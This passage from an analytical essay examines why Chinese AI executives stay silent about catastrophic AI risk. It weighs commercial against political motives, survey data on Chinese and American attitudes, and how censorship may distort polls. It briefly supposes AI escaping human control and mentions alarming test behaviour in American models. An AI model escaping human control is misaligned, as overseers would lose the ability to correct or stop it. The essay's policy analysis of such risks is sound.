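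Su also thinks China's central control over infrastructure might help it respond to an AI disaster. But that control would help only if officials notice the problem in time and the AI is running on machines they control. Anyone who downloads an open Chinese model can run it anywhere. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

Kuo also reports that Chinese media call the American warnings "fear marketing". Jie Cai told Kuo that most people in Chinese AI circles pay no attention to the warnings. That is one person's impression, but we would expect such indifference if the commercial explanation were right.

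### What the public thinks

Executives might also keep quiet because few people in China want to hear warnings. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by The New York Times, 69 percent of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

The Melbourne researchers designed the survey, collected the data and analysed the results (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*).

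That is about 1,000 people per country on average. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so chance cannot explain a 34-point gap. Bias could still distort the gap, for instance if the Chinese sample left out people who rarely use the internet.

Other surveys found the same pattern, though they put the question in different ways, so the figures do not show a trend.

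| Survey | Chinese who see more benefit than harm | Americans who do |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | 78% | 35% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | 69% | 35% |
| Stanford report, 2026 | more than 85% | less than 45% |

A survey of students at elite Chinese universities asked more directly about catastrophe. In the version on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only about 7 percent thought the harm could be greater. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that the students rated misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Chinese labs recruit from such universities, so a founder may hear little worry from new staff either.

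The students nevertheless strongly supported regulation. KPMG's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes Chinese respondents as wary of AI even though they scored among the highest on trust and excitement. It also reports that 93 percent of employees in China use AI at work, compared with 58 percent worldwide. People can use and like AI and still want it controlled. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government not to permit harmful ones.

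Chinese readers are also interested in the warnings. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 pieces in mainland media about four Western essays on advanced AI, one of them by Amodei. The Chinese writers summarised the dangers credibly and with urgency, but often avoided discussing the rivalry with the United States and the party's control. This suggests that the politics around AI risk is more sensitive in mainland media than the risk itself.

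### Polling under censorship

Censorship can distort such surveys in two ways. Respondents may hide their opinions because optimism about AI is official policy and they are not sure who will see their answers. Or they may answer honestly after years of reading news with the bad parts censored, such as posts about self-driving car crashes. In the second case the poll is accurate, but the state has partly shaped the opinion it measures. Yaqiu Wang's phrase "control, not consent" could describe both cases.

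Researchers can test for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They ask half the sample how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and ask the other half the same question with a sensitive statement added, such as "AI could escape human control". Nobody has to say which statements they accept. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30 percent accept the sensitive one. If far fewer admit to it when asked directly, people are holding back. The method wouldn't detect opinions that censorship had already changed.

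Even an accurate poll on benefits and risks is weak evidence of what people think about catastrophe, because a person who expects cheaper medicine and sees a small chance of disaster may still answer that the benefits are greater. Executives also help shape public opinion. If the people who build AI never describe it as dangerous, their customers have less reason to think it is, so the lack of public concern that is supposed to explain the executives' silence is partly a result of it.

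### Commercial, political or neither

The reasons given in September and afterwards do not divide neatly between business and politics.

| Reason | Kind |
|---|---|
| Chinese labs are too far behind to see the risks | Neither in itself, though American chip controls and the cost of serving customers both widen the gap |
| American labs will solve the safety problems first | Commercial, since borrowing is cheaper |
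| The Americans want to protect their market | Commercial rivalry |
| The Americans want to hold China back | Political, but about foreign policy and not about fear of Chinese officials |
| The state could shut down a rogue AI | Political confidence, which is almost the opposite of fear |
| The public is not worried | Commercial if executives follow their customers, political as far as censors shape opinion |

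None of the speakers gave fear of punishment as a reason, but this is weak evidence against censorship, because an executive who feared punishment would be unlikely to tell Reuters. Xu's stated reason is stronger evidence of his motive. He publicly admitted that Chinese AI may be well behind, at a time when self-reliance is national policy, and people rarely invent reasons that embarrass their own side. The commerce ministry's complaint about hegemony is weaker evidence of its motive because it carried no such embarrassment.

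Commentators should also apply the same standard to both countries. If Anthropic's share listing proves that Amodei's warning is a commercial tactic, then Huawei's chip sales prove the same about Xu's call for speed. A commercial interest is a reason to examine either argument more closely, but it does not show that the speaker is insincere.

Xu's explanation also may not apply to Eddie Wu, Liang Wenfeng or Yang Zhilin, who have not explained their own silence. Xu runs a company that mainly supplies equipment for other people's AI projects, and he said only that his explanation "maybe" holds for developers in general. He does expect Chinese developers to share the American leaders' judgment once their models are strong enough. If a Chinese lab matches the American models that caused the alarm and finds the same behaviour in its own tests, but its chief executive still says nothing, then technical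 lag was not the main reason for the silence.
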